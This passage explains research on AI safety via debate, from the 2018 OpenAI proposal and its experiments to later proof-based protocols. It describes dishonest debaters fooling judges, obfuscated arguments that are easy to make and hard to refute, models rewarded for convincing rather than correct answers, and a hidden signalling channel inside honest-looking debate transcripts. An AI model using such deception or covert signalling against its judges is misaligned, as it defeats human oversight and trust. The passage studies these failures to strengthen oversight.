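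The parts of the two schemes also match up fairly well. Irving and colleagues described amplification as a system with an answerer, a questioner that produces subquestions, and a checker that combines the answers. The answerer is like one of the debaters, and the checker is like the judge. In OpenAI's 2018 amplification experiment, a single network, H′, was both questioner and checker.

The schemes differ most in how they train the questioner. In amplification, it learns to imitate the subquestions that people ask, whereas in debate, Bob learns to ask whatever will expose flaws in Alice's answers. Developers could remove much of this difference by training amplification's questioner to find flaws in the answerer's responses, or by training debaters on examples of human arguments. Amplification also gives feedback on each step, while debate rewards the outcome of the whole game, but developers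 can change that too.

### Why Irving preferred debate

Irving's main reason was that people may not think of the right subquestion. He cited an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of CVs identical except for the name. Applicants with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks. If the people splitting a hiring decision into subquestions don't realise that they may be biased, they won't ask whether the name has affected their judgment, and the bias can affect every branch of the tree. In a debate, Bob can raise the possibility of bias.

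This help should also make the person's job easier. Irving expected that people would need a fair amount of training to split up questions reliably, and he wasn't confident that training would be enough. Christiano and Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller leaned towards having people first ask how to approach a question. For example, someone asked where to go on holiday might start by asking how to decide. Irving found this messy and preferred to start with a possible answer, such as Bali or Alaska, and argue from there.

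A debate can also be much shorter than an amplification tree. A tree that chooses the best of 1,000 destinations by comparing two at a time needs about ten levels, because each level halves the number that remain. The same choice takes two statements in a debate, where Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if he can, so Alice wins only if she names the best one.

Finally, debate is the kind of game that machine learning systems already play well. It has two players, one wins what the other loses, and both can see every move. For small games of this kind, there is a fast method of finding an equilibrium. Nobody knows a fast method that works in general for games with more players, or for games where the players' interests don't directly conflict.

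But short debates work only if Bob is good at finding flaws. Irving's example is the claim that there are no black swans in a world that has exactly one. Bob can refute it by pointing to the swan, but if he isn't strong enough to find it, Alice wins with a false answer. Amplification is safer in this case because a person could divide the world into regions and ask about each one, which would be slow but wouldn't depend on one opponent knowing where to look. Irving thought this was perhaps amplification's biggest advantage.

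Amplification can also expand more gradually than debate. Developers can train a model on simple questions, freeze what it has learned and use that for harder ones, and at least in principle they can repeat this indefinitely. Debates have to get longer as questions get harder, and Irving expected that people would eventually need another method or have to build debate into a larger scheme.

His preference therefore makes most sense for questions where people are likely to overlook something and a model is likely to notice it. This is only partly a reason to prefer debate itself, because amplification could also find subquestions that people miss, and work with shorter trees, if developers trained its questioner adversarially. Amplification would then depend on the questioner's strength, as debate depends on Bob's.

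### Six pixels instead of an argument

In 2018, language models weren't good enough to hold a debate, so for their first test Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and had the debaters reveal pixels instead of making statements. The debaters' advantage over the judge was that they could see the whole image, not that they were cleverer.

The judge was a small image-recognition network from an online tutorial, with only its input changed. Irving and colleagues trained it to recognise digits from a few non-black pixels chosen at random. It identified 48.2% of the digits correctly from four pixels and 59.4% from six.

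They then had an honest debater argue for the true digit and a liar argue for a wrong one. The two took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, and neither could misreport a pixel. After four or six pixels, the judge decided which of the two digits was more likely. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post about the paper, shows a game in which the image is a 5 and the liar says it is a 6. The liar reveals the curve at the bottom, which both digits share, and the honest debater reveals pixels at the top right, which most 6s don't have.

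Both debaters chose pixels using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many possible continuations before choosing a move, rather than a trained model. For each pixel, they tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate how each would end, so their play approximated the best possible against this judge.

The liar had to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed, but it could try each of the nine wrong digits and won if any of them fooled the judge. This makes the comparison with random pixels fairly even, since the true digit has to beat all nine alternatives in both cases. In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

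| Pixels | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar doesn't commit | Debate, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar had to commit to an answer, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% with random pixels to 85.2% with four pixels, and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. Much of this gain came from the commitment. If the honest debater knew that the liar was claiming a 6, for example, it could look for pixels that ruled out a 6. If the liar could change its answer, the honest debater had to rule out every other answer at once. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, it won only 51.0% of those games, barely better than the 48.2% with random pixels.

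Lying debaters did best when they claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was especially likely to mistake a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have a line.

The experiment shows that honesty can have a large advantage when both sides play well, but not that a model would learn to be honest, because the researchers chose which debater would lie and didn't train either one. The judge was also small and the debaters needed no large model, so a university group could have run the experiment, and we can't learn much from it about OpenAI as a host.

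The MNIST experiment can't show whether debate works with human judges, who have to decide whether a statement is true before they can use it. The MNIST judge received only real pixels. It was limited mainly by a lack of information, which well-chosen pixels can reduce, whereas a person may have all the relevant information and still reach the wrong verdict because she doesn't understand a concept or doesn't want to give up a belief. Irving and colleagues left formal experiments with people for later, but they built a website where people could try informal debates about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog.

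## Human judges and the obfuscated-arguments problem

In early 2019, language models couldn't debate well enough for the debates to be worth judging. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that OpenAI was working on what he called zero-step or one-step debate, in which a single model answers a question and a person decides whether the answer is good. To test whether people can judge longer debates before models could hold them, he and his colleagues had people play every role. Two people who knew a subject argued about it, one of them lying, and a third person who didn't know the subject had to decide which one was honest.

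On the website about cats and dogs, debaters could say anything and draw rectangles to mark an ear or a tail, but the judge saw only the rectangles and, at the end, one real pixel from each side. The honest debater usually won. However, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described a trick the judge can use. The judge gives each debater 15 seconds to list as many details as possible, which is easy for someone describing a real cat and hard for someone inventing one. A model might invent details fluently, so an honest win achieved this way is not evidence about debates between models.

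### Two debates about computer science

OpenAI's researchers also tried a few informal debates between experts. One was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. BPP is like P, except that the polynomial-time program may toss coins and occasionally be wrong. A layperson sat in on the debate but said little, and early on they misunderstood how Irving, the honest debater, had framed the question. Irving didn't realise this and never corrected it, so he seemed to have the harder case to make, and the layperson picked the dishonest debater.

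In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can tell whether any combination of true and false inputs makes a circuit output "true". The liar claimed that it takes about N² steps for N inputs, which would be very fast. The honest debater asked for the algorithm, and then for the exact rule behind one of its steps. Each side could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest debater quoted one stating that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. After the liar's step, they no longer added up to 1, which a judge can check without knowing much about quantum computers.

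Everyone who judged this debate, including several people who only read the transcript, picked the honest side. Irving and Askell offered it as an illustration rather than data, and one success after one failure doesn't show that the judge's questions made the difference. But the debate illustrates the researchers' hope that a broad disagreement would narrow to something a layperson could check.

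### The case for social scientists

Irving and Amanda Askell, his co-author and colleague at OpenAI, argued that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. Debaters have a reason to point out a judge's bias if she is willing to give it up, but they learn to confirm it if she enjoys hearing it confirmed. They guessed that debate might work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, and make matters worse otherwise. They didn't know which side of the threshold most people were on.

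Machine learning researchers couldn't settle this alone, and Irving admitted that nobody on the project had experience running experiments on people. He and Askell wanted psychologists, political scientists and others to find out who judges well, whether the skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether training improves it. Their model was Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals and that brief training helps. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, they wrote that the company planned to hire social scientists to work on this full time.

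Such experiments are hard to design. The experimenters have to know the right answer, but the judge must not know it, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters also need to lie well. Experts spend their careers trying to explain their subject truthfully, so they may be poor liars, and the honest debater could win for that reason alone. This would make debate look safer than it is, the error that most worried Irving and Askell. They thought a negative result might be easier to trust, since they expected alignment to get harder as systems improved.

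### Physics questions for people who don't know physics

*Writeup*, published in early 2020 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The main researchers were Beth Barnes (previously research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist), Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. They compared their problem to paying a physicist according to how good her answers look to someone who knows no physics, when she could earn more by being glib than by being right.

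The team first had debaters exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the transcripts. The workers rushed, but debates were still unreliable with better judges, who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Barnes and colleagues then stopped comparing debate statistically with simpler methods and adopted a stricter goal, that judges pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The researchers mostly tested new rules among themselves, because they were still finding failures easily.

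The team took its questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Such questions need little mathematics, but they confuse attentive people who haven't studied the concepts. The team had trouble with a question about Slinky toys because videos showed what happened, but none of the debaters could explain why.

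One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other tried to win with a worse one. The judge knew that exactly one of them was honest, so her job was to catch a lie, which the team considered easier than weighing two whole cases against each other. They worried that this setup might not suit training, because a model that lies a little less than before could still lose every debate and receive no reward for the improvement.

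### How the dishonest debaters won

| What the dishonest debater did | How the team changed the rules |
|---|---|
| dodged questions or pretended not to understand them | each round is about one specific claim from the round before |
| made true claims that together gave a false impression | debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
| exploited doubts about whether a statement counts as true | the judge picks the better of two answers |
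| used the same phrase in different senses | debaters can cross-examine each other |
| kept returning to the same point | a debater pays part of its score to choose the next point |
| exaggerated its confidence in claims that were probably true | scores depend on how accurate each debater's probabilities are |

In the 2019 version of the structured game, each debater simultaneously gave two to four short claims in support of a position, so that neither could set the terms alone. Each then objected to the other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or contest it, and one contested objection became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

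The judge can't reliably choose which objection to pursue, because she doesn't know which side has made a mistake. The debaters do know, but a liar would choose something irrelevant and play for a draw. Barnes explained the solution on AXRP in April 2021, which is to make debaters give up points to choose. An honest debater can do this several times in a row, because the choices lead to the liar's mistake and a win worth more than the points given up. A liar who gives up points to explore an honest argument never finds a mistake, so he only loses points.

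The scoring rule deals with a different sort of cheating. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater gives that figure while the liar says 99.99%. If the judge simply rewards whoever turns out closer, the liar wins 98% of the time. The team instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability it had given to what turned out to be the case. The liar's expected gain over the honest debater is then

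$$0.98\,\ln\frac{0.9999}{0.98} + 0.02\,\ln\frac{0.0001}{0.02} \approx -0.086$$

The liar still comes out slightly ahead most of the time, but the rare large loss outweighs those gains.

### Cross-examination

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one debate, the liar argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, more of it does end up under water, but the water level needn't rise because the air pocket was already displacing water. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would raise the level, but the iceberg doesn't displace more. When the honest debater attacked one half of the argument, the liar adopted the meaning that made that half true.

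Explaining this to a judge takes more than 250 characters. Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. She discussed this with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

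This is easy with models. Developers save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which half of the argument the opponent is attacking. If it gives the same meaning every time it is asked, the honest debater attacks the half that this meaning makes false. If its answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

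Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues let debaters replay the debate from an earlier round if an answer surprised them. This relied on good faith. They also proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, but hadn't tested that when they wrote up the work.

In theory, cross-examination also lets the judge settle harder questions, extending the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The team also suspected that the new game had no equilibrium, because a debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own saved copies, and the debater, opponent and copies are all the same model. Training might therefore never stabilize.

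### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

While playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes found a problem that none of these rules solved. She was sure that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that water would squirt farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

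In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* named this the obfuscated-arguments problem. The liar presents a long argument that needs every step to hold, but a few don't. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

It's surprisingly easy to build one. Suppose that F is false and the liar wants to defend it. The liar picks a related statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims:

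$$(1)\; A \qquad\qquad (2)\; A \Rightarrow F$$

If A is true, the second claim is false, because something true can't imply something false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is automatically true. Either way, exactly one of the two is false, and anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The liar can then defend each claim in the same way, using new statements, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds in all, there are 128 claims, and still only one is false.

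Suppose Alice is lying and presents an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. Bob knows her conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. If he challenges one, 99 times out of 100 it is sound, so the judge finds no error and has no reason to side with him.

Now suppose Alice is honest and all 100 steps are sound. Bob is the liar this time, and he insists there is an error but says he can't locate it. The judge checks the step he challenges and again finds nothing wrong. If she first thought the two situations equally likely, finding one sound step raises her probability that Alice is honest from 50% to only 50.25%.

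The judge can't solve this problem by adopting a firmer rule. If arguments win unless someone finds a flaw, liars will make obfuscated arguments, and if a debater can win by insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere, liars will say that about honest arguments.

The judge's chance of finding the false step rises only in proportion to the number of steps she checks, so to have a 90% chance she has to check 90 of the 100. At that point the debate saves her little work, and the debaters might as well write out their arguments for someone to check line by line. Random checks do work for arguments that fail only when many steps are wrong. If 30 of the 100 steps were false, five checks would find at least one of them about 84% of the time.

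This undermines what made debate attractive in 2018. When Alice and Bob argued about how many primes there are below 16, Bob knew at every stage which half of the range she had miscounted. If he had known only that her total was wrong, he would have had to guess which half four times, with a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the false claim. For primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the chance would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Irving and colleagues could rely on Bob to choose correctly because their theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When debaters' computing power is limited, a false argument can be much harder to refute than to make.

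The later rules don't help, because they all depend on the honest debater knowing which step is false. Cross-examining a saved copy of Alice doesn't reveal it, since she doesn't know either. Bob also incurs a penalty each time he chooses where to look, and he usually gains nothing from it.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate could fail if finding the best move took too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. Barnes said on AXRP that they had looked over a number of such arguments and judged that a debater could get good at making them, but hadn't robustly shown this by experiment. She still thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful" than they had hoped.

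### Could a judge learn to recognise these arguments?

Some obfuscated arguments look suspicious. RSA-2048 is a very large number that tests show isn't prime, though nobody knows its factors. A liar could pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be wrong, but an opponent who could reliably say which would have made real progress toward factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool anyone for long. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and checking a primality test is comparatively easy, so failing to find an error in the test is much stronger evidence than failing to find one in the liar's claims.

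They found no such giveaway in the physics arguments. Length doesn't distinguish them, because honest arguments can be long too. Two honest arguments that they wrote out for comparison each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know physics.

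The liar's argument may not reflect how anyone would reach the conclusion, but an honest expert often can't give her real reasons either. If she solved the problem by an instinct developed over years of practice, she then has to construct an explanation from simpler steps for the judge.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the expert may have only a feeling that the liar's approach makes things messy, which is hard to prove to a layperson. Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument before the debate begins, which works when the argument is short enough. Barnes and Christiano concluded, in terms of the 2018 analogy, that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust answers only to problems in the class MA, where someone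 writes down a complete proof and the judge checks it with the help of random choices. Researchers had hoped for PSPACE, and then NEXP.

This gap exists because a model may reach its answer by a short route that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, published in 2024, points out that a version of the argument that people can judge may be far too long for the model to produce. Researchers have since designed protocols that try to avoid this problem.

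### Does amplification have the same problem?

Barnes and Christiano thought the obfuscated-arguments problem might be an important limitation for amplification too. A reply under their post describes the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a way of splitting a question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. If a person splits a question into 100 parts and the model gets one wrong without detecting the error, the combined answer may be wrong. The tree of subquestions looks like one that leads to a right answer, and people can't always tell the two apart without expanding the whole tree.

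Amplification has an advantage over debate here, at least when models learn by imitation, because the person who splits the question is trying to answer it correctly, whereas a dishonest debater gains by finding a split that hides the error. This advantage is weaker in the version Christiano preferred, where models learn from scores. A model rewarded for convincing answers could end up producing obfuscated arguments simply because they score well.

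Both methods also have trouble with patterns that a model has learned from data and can't break into steps. To defend one in a debate, the model would have to show how well the pattern fit each part of the training data, which nothing in training requires it to remember. Barnes and Christiano suggested working on ways to trust what models learn from data instead of making them argue for it. Christiano's group at ARC worked on a closely related problem the following year.

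### What OpenAI contributed to these experiments

None of this work used a language model, so it didn't depend on OpenAI's computers. The company paid for staff time, contractors who debated, and online workers who judged. For the later experiments, the team accepted only judges who passed a short test of attention and reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. William Saunders built a web interface for the debates. A university could have afforded all of this, and Ought was running similar games in 2019.

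Another organisation would have found it harder to bring the same people together. Irving and Christiano could spend months testing debate with Barnes, who did much of the day-to-day work. Christiano's conversation with Voss led to the best of the new rules. Irving was one of the main researchers in 2019, but by December 2020 he was among those thanked for feedback.

The experiments changed the proposal as well as testing it. The two debaters, the weaker judge and the reward for winning stayed the same, but a free exchange of statements became a structured game with cross-examination and payments. The researchers also came to expect much less of debate. Their work wasn't quite the programme Irving and Askell had called for, with social scientists and statistically significant results. Barnes told AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing. Working informally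 let the team fix the rules quickly, but it also meant that their most important finding rested largely on their own judgment of a few physics arguments. By the time of that interview, Barnes had stopped working on debate.

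## Debate protocols with proofs after OpenAI

The 2018 theorem about debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and obfuscated arguments become a problem once that power is limited. Irving kept working on this problem after moving to DeepMind. In November 2023, he and two colleagues there, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, published a form of debate for debaters with limited computing time.

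### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires that an honest debater be able to win without doing much more work than it takes to answer the question, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It also requires that the number of human judgments stay the same however long the reasoning gets. The 2018 theorem guaranteed neither, because it let the honest debater take exponentially many steps and the judge's work could grow with the size of the question.

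Complexity theorists had shown decades earlier that a single powerful prover can convince a weak checker of any true answer in PSPACE. But their proof needs the exact rules that make an answer right, and nobody can write down the rules of human judgment. A computation that depends on human judgment has to ask a person, and the single-prover theorem is false for computations that include such questions. Two competing debaters offer a way around this.

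The new protocol treats the reasoning as a plan in ordinary language, in which some steps require human judgment. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step. If Bob thinks a step is wrong, he points to it, and the judge checks only that step, even if the plan has a million steps. The judge doesn't have to read the rest, because the debaters can cross-examine saved copies of each other, as in OpenAI's 2019 experiments.

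Bob can find the mistake because he has time to redo all million steps himself. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out everything, so she can't rely on a part that would take too long to check. The drawback is that she needs an argument that a patient person could have checked from beginning to end. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that debaters with limited time could be trusted only on questions of roughly this kind. Under the 2023 protocol the judge has much less to read, but the result doesn't extend debate to the harder questions that people had hoped it would answer.

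People also disagree, so the protocol has a version in which human judgments are partly random. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to review the published studies, leaving out any with clear flaws. Alice leaves one out and predicts that 75% of raters would agree it is flawed. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

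Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long plan. The theorem therefore applies to plans that limit this effect by a factor K, so that if the probabilities of human answers shift by at most ε, the probability that the plan ends in "yes" shifts by at most about Kε. The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the plan. It is constant for a given K, but it can be large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million judgments for a single dispute. Proofs often use generous constants like this, and nobody would use them to run the protocol in practice.

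The problem the paper addresses and cross-examination both came from OpenAI. Much of the rest came from complexity theory, including "doubly efficient" proofs, which computer scientists had developed for checking work done by an untrusted server. Of the paper's three authors, only Irving had co-written the 2018 paper.

### Bob estimates instead of accusing

Writing out every step is often impractical. For example, a programmer submitting a large software change would have to document every line thoroughly enough to answer any possible criticism in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow a single path through a tree of claims, but changes the roles of the two debaters. By then Irving had moved to the UK AI Security Institute, while Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were still at DeepMind.

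1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they start again from step 1.
5. At the bottom of the tree, a person judges the last claim.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates don't fit his previous one and she correctly predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, the person's judgment replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

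Bob no longer has to find the one false step among the 100 in the obfuscated argument. He can say that each step is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 99% chance of being true. To win much, Alice has to find a step where 99% is badly wrong, and she doesn't know where to look either. The step she picks is almost certainly true, so Bob is off by one percentage point and she earns very little. If she then obfuscates that step in the same way, his error shrinks to about one in 10,000.

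Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can find good probabilities for every dishonest argument if he has somewhat more computing power than Alice. He plays copies of her against each other many times and adjusts his estimates until, on average, she can't tell them from the truth. How much more power he needs depends on how many subclaims Alice makes at a time. If she makes q, the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is 10.

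### Stable and unstable arguments

Now suppose Alice is honest and all 100 steps are true. Bob can lie by giving the same estimates as before, saying that one step is false and that nobody knows which. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice still earns very little. The judge can't tell the two situations apart, and the protocol rejects both arguments.

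Honest arguments therefore need what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Take any set of estimates that is wrong about each subclaim with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A low ρ means that nobody can overturn the conclusion without being clearly wrong about at least one of the subclaims.

| Argument | What has to be wrong to overturn it | ρ |
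|---|---|---|
| a proof that needs all of its 100 steps | 1 step of the 100 | 100 |
| a majority of 99 studies, 50 of which agree | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| a majority of 99 studies, 66 of which agree | 17 of the 66 | about 4 |

In the last case, a lying Bob has to spread at least 17 errors over 66 studies. He is off by an average of 26 percentage points per study, so Alice can pick a study where he is off by at least that much.

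The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that Alice can make up for earlier rounds in which Bob lied consistently. At some point either Bob or the human judge has to tell the truth, and an honest Alice then wins more than she could have lost so far. If the tree has d levels, she can count on an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A dishonest Alice faces an upper limit:

$$\text{average reward} \le \frac{P(\text{Alice answers correctly})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

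Here η is an error term that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. Apart from that term, Alice does best by always answering correctly. But with ρ = 4 and ten levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only about one four-millionth of the most she could win in the final round, and a training run would have to detect that difference. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, have since trained language models on this game to study where its incentives go wrong.

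The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong. That version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, whereas the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen (UC Berkeley), Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun (both UT Austin) found and fixed the error, and became co-authors on the July 2026 revision.

### Does this solve the problem Barnes found?

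When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Barnes wrote that she was really impressed by the technical work. But she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

Barnes had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but the new protocol still rejects any honest argument that isn't stable, including every proof that needs all of its steps. Barnes said the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post. Brown-Cohen and Irving mostly agreed. They wrote that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, and that they hadn't shown whether most questions have stable arguments. The 2026 revision keeps its title but claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

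How much this matters depends on how often people can replace a long chain of reasoning with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better by arguing this way. But a judge also has to know that the evidence is independent, unlike, for example, ten studies that share one bad dataset.

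The proof also requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows, and its guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger. One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or reasoning.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, starts from the objection that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi use a single prover instead. They get around the old theorem's failure by adding conditions, including that the answer must survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments. This condition is close to stability, so a protocol with one prover still needs robust arguments.

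### A guarantee for every question

Another weakness of the prover-estimator theorem is that it shows only that some Bob can beat Alice's strategy once she has committed to it. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and he is sure to do well only on average over many questions.

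*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that avoids both limitations. Brown-Cohen, who is still at DeepMind, is an author, as are the three university researchers who corrected the earlier theorem, but Irving is not.

Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but now she also says which of them are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive (its ρ is above an agreed limit), in which case she loses immediately, or pick a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument. The debate then continues from that subclaim, and at the end a person checks one claim.

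Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her, but this time she is lying and most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of her 66 claims must then be false, so Bob has a 26% chance of finding a false one if he checks one at random, even if he knows nothing about the studies. This works because random checks catch arguments with many false steps, and the sensitivity rule forces Alice to make arguments of that kind.

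The chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level, and so at least 1/ρᵈ over d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. A dishonest Alice may well go undetected in a single debate, but the chance of catching her at least once in 147 debates, each needing one human judgment, is at least 90%. By comparison, the full tree would have 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom.

Li and colleagues showed that this makes honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning each one's best choice whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for every individual question. They expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train for in practice, though they didn't train any models. The protocol works for exactly the same problems as prover-estimator debate, those that Alice can split into stable arguments whose subclaims she can answer, so she still loses with an unstable proof.

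They also proved that nobody can do fundamentally better if human judgment is a black box that can only be consulted. Even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree, about ρᵈ consultations are necessary, including Bob's own predictions of what a person would say. This also holds for doubly-efficient debate, because Bob goes through the whole argument even though the judge checks only one step.

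To get further, researchers would have to drop one of the proof's assumptions. One option is to let a protocol use the inner workings of human judgment, but Li and colleagues admit that this seems implausible. They also ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes had suggested something similar in 2025, a protocol that detects when the debaters would know which branch contains a flaw.

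The concept of sensitivity behind this result comes from a branch of complexity theory that studies how many queries an algorithm has to make. By this stage, OpenAI's contribution was the debate game and the problem of obfuscated arguments. Nobody who wrote the October paper had worked on OpenAI's debate papers.

### When the judges are wrong

All of these proofs treat human judgment as the standard of correctness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points this out and studies a person who can make mistakes while checking a single model's claim. Extra checks make that person less likely to accept a false claim, but each one is also another chance to reject a true one, as in Ought's film-review experiment.

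More judges can help with random mistakes, but a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about systematic ones. If people always rate pleasant claims as probable, Alice can choose her subclaims to exploit this. Irving called this a big issue. He thinks of debate as a faster way to get the result that people would reach by working through every branch, so if human bias makes that result wrong, the debate's result will be wrong too. He was particularly worried about AI systems that do safety research, because people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

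### An honest verdict with a hidden message

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) warn in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that Alice can win honestly while also pursuing some other aim. She usually has several ways to lead the judge to the right verdict, since she can choose which true facts to mention, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

The three researchers, at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, showed this mathematically for doubly-efficient debate. In the version with random human judgments, Alice predicts how people would answer at each step, and the judge allows a small margin of error (1/600 when K = 1). Alice can make her predictions slightly too high to signal one thing and slightly too low to signal another. Each signal carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and she is still about as likely to win.

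The result proves that such a channel exists, but not that it can influence anyone. Holland and colleagues measure the information present in what the judge sees, whether or not she notices or understands it. A person is unlikely to pick up a pattern of shifts smaller than a fifth of a percentage point, though another AI system reading the transcript might. The broader point Holland and colleagues make about framing and selection is more worrying for human judges, but the mathematics doesn't cover it.

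They propose a partial solution, in which the cross-examiner looks for errors that persist over many rounds instead of testing each prediction alone. This requires more work from the judge and doesn't guarantee that the transcript is free of hidden information. Li and colleagues' protocol may also help a little, because a person sees only one small claim per debate. But Alice still decides how to split the question, so she keeps some control over which claim that is.

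### Can a model learn to win honestly?

Proofs about debate show that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They also doubt that advanced AI will differ from people mainly in its ability to solve enormous computational problems. They think it is more likely to have learned facts about the world that people haven't, so they centre their model on learning.

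In that model, the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides. They answer one question after another and see only her verdicts, never the correct answers. One of Lechner and colleagues' examples has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. The first argument always leads to the right verdict, while the second makes the judge agree with whatever the opponent says. If Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and Bob agrees with her, she wins every time and never changes her answer.

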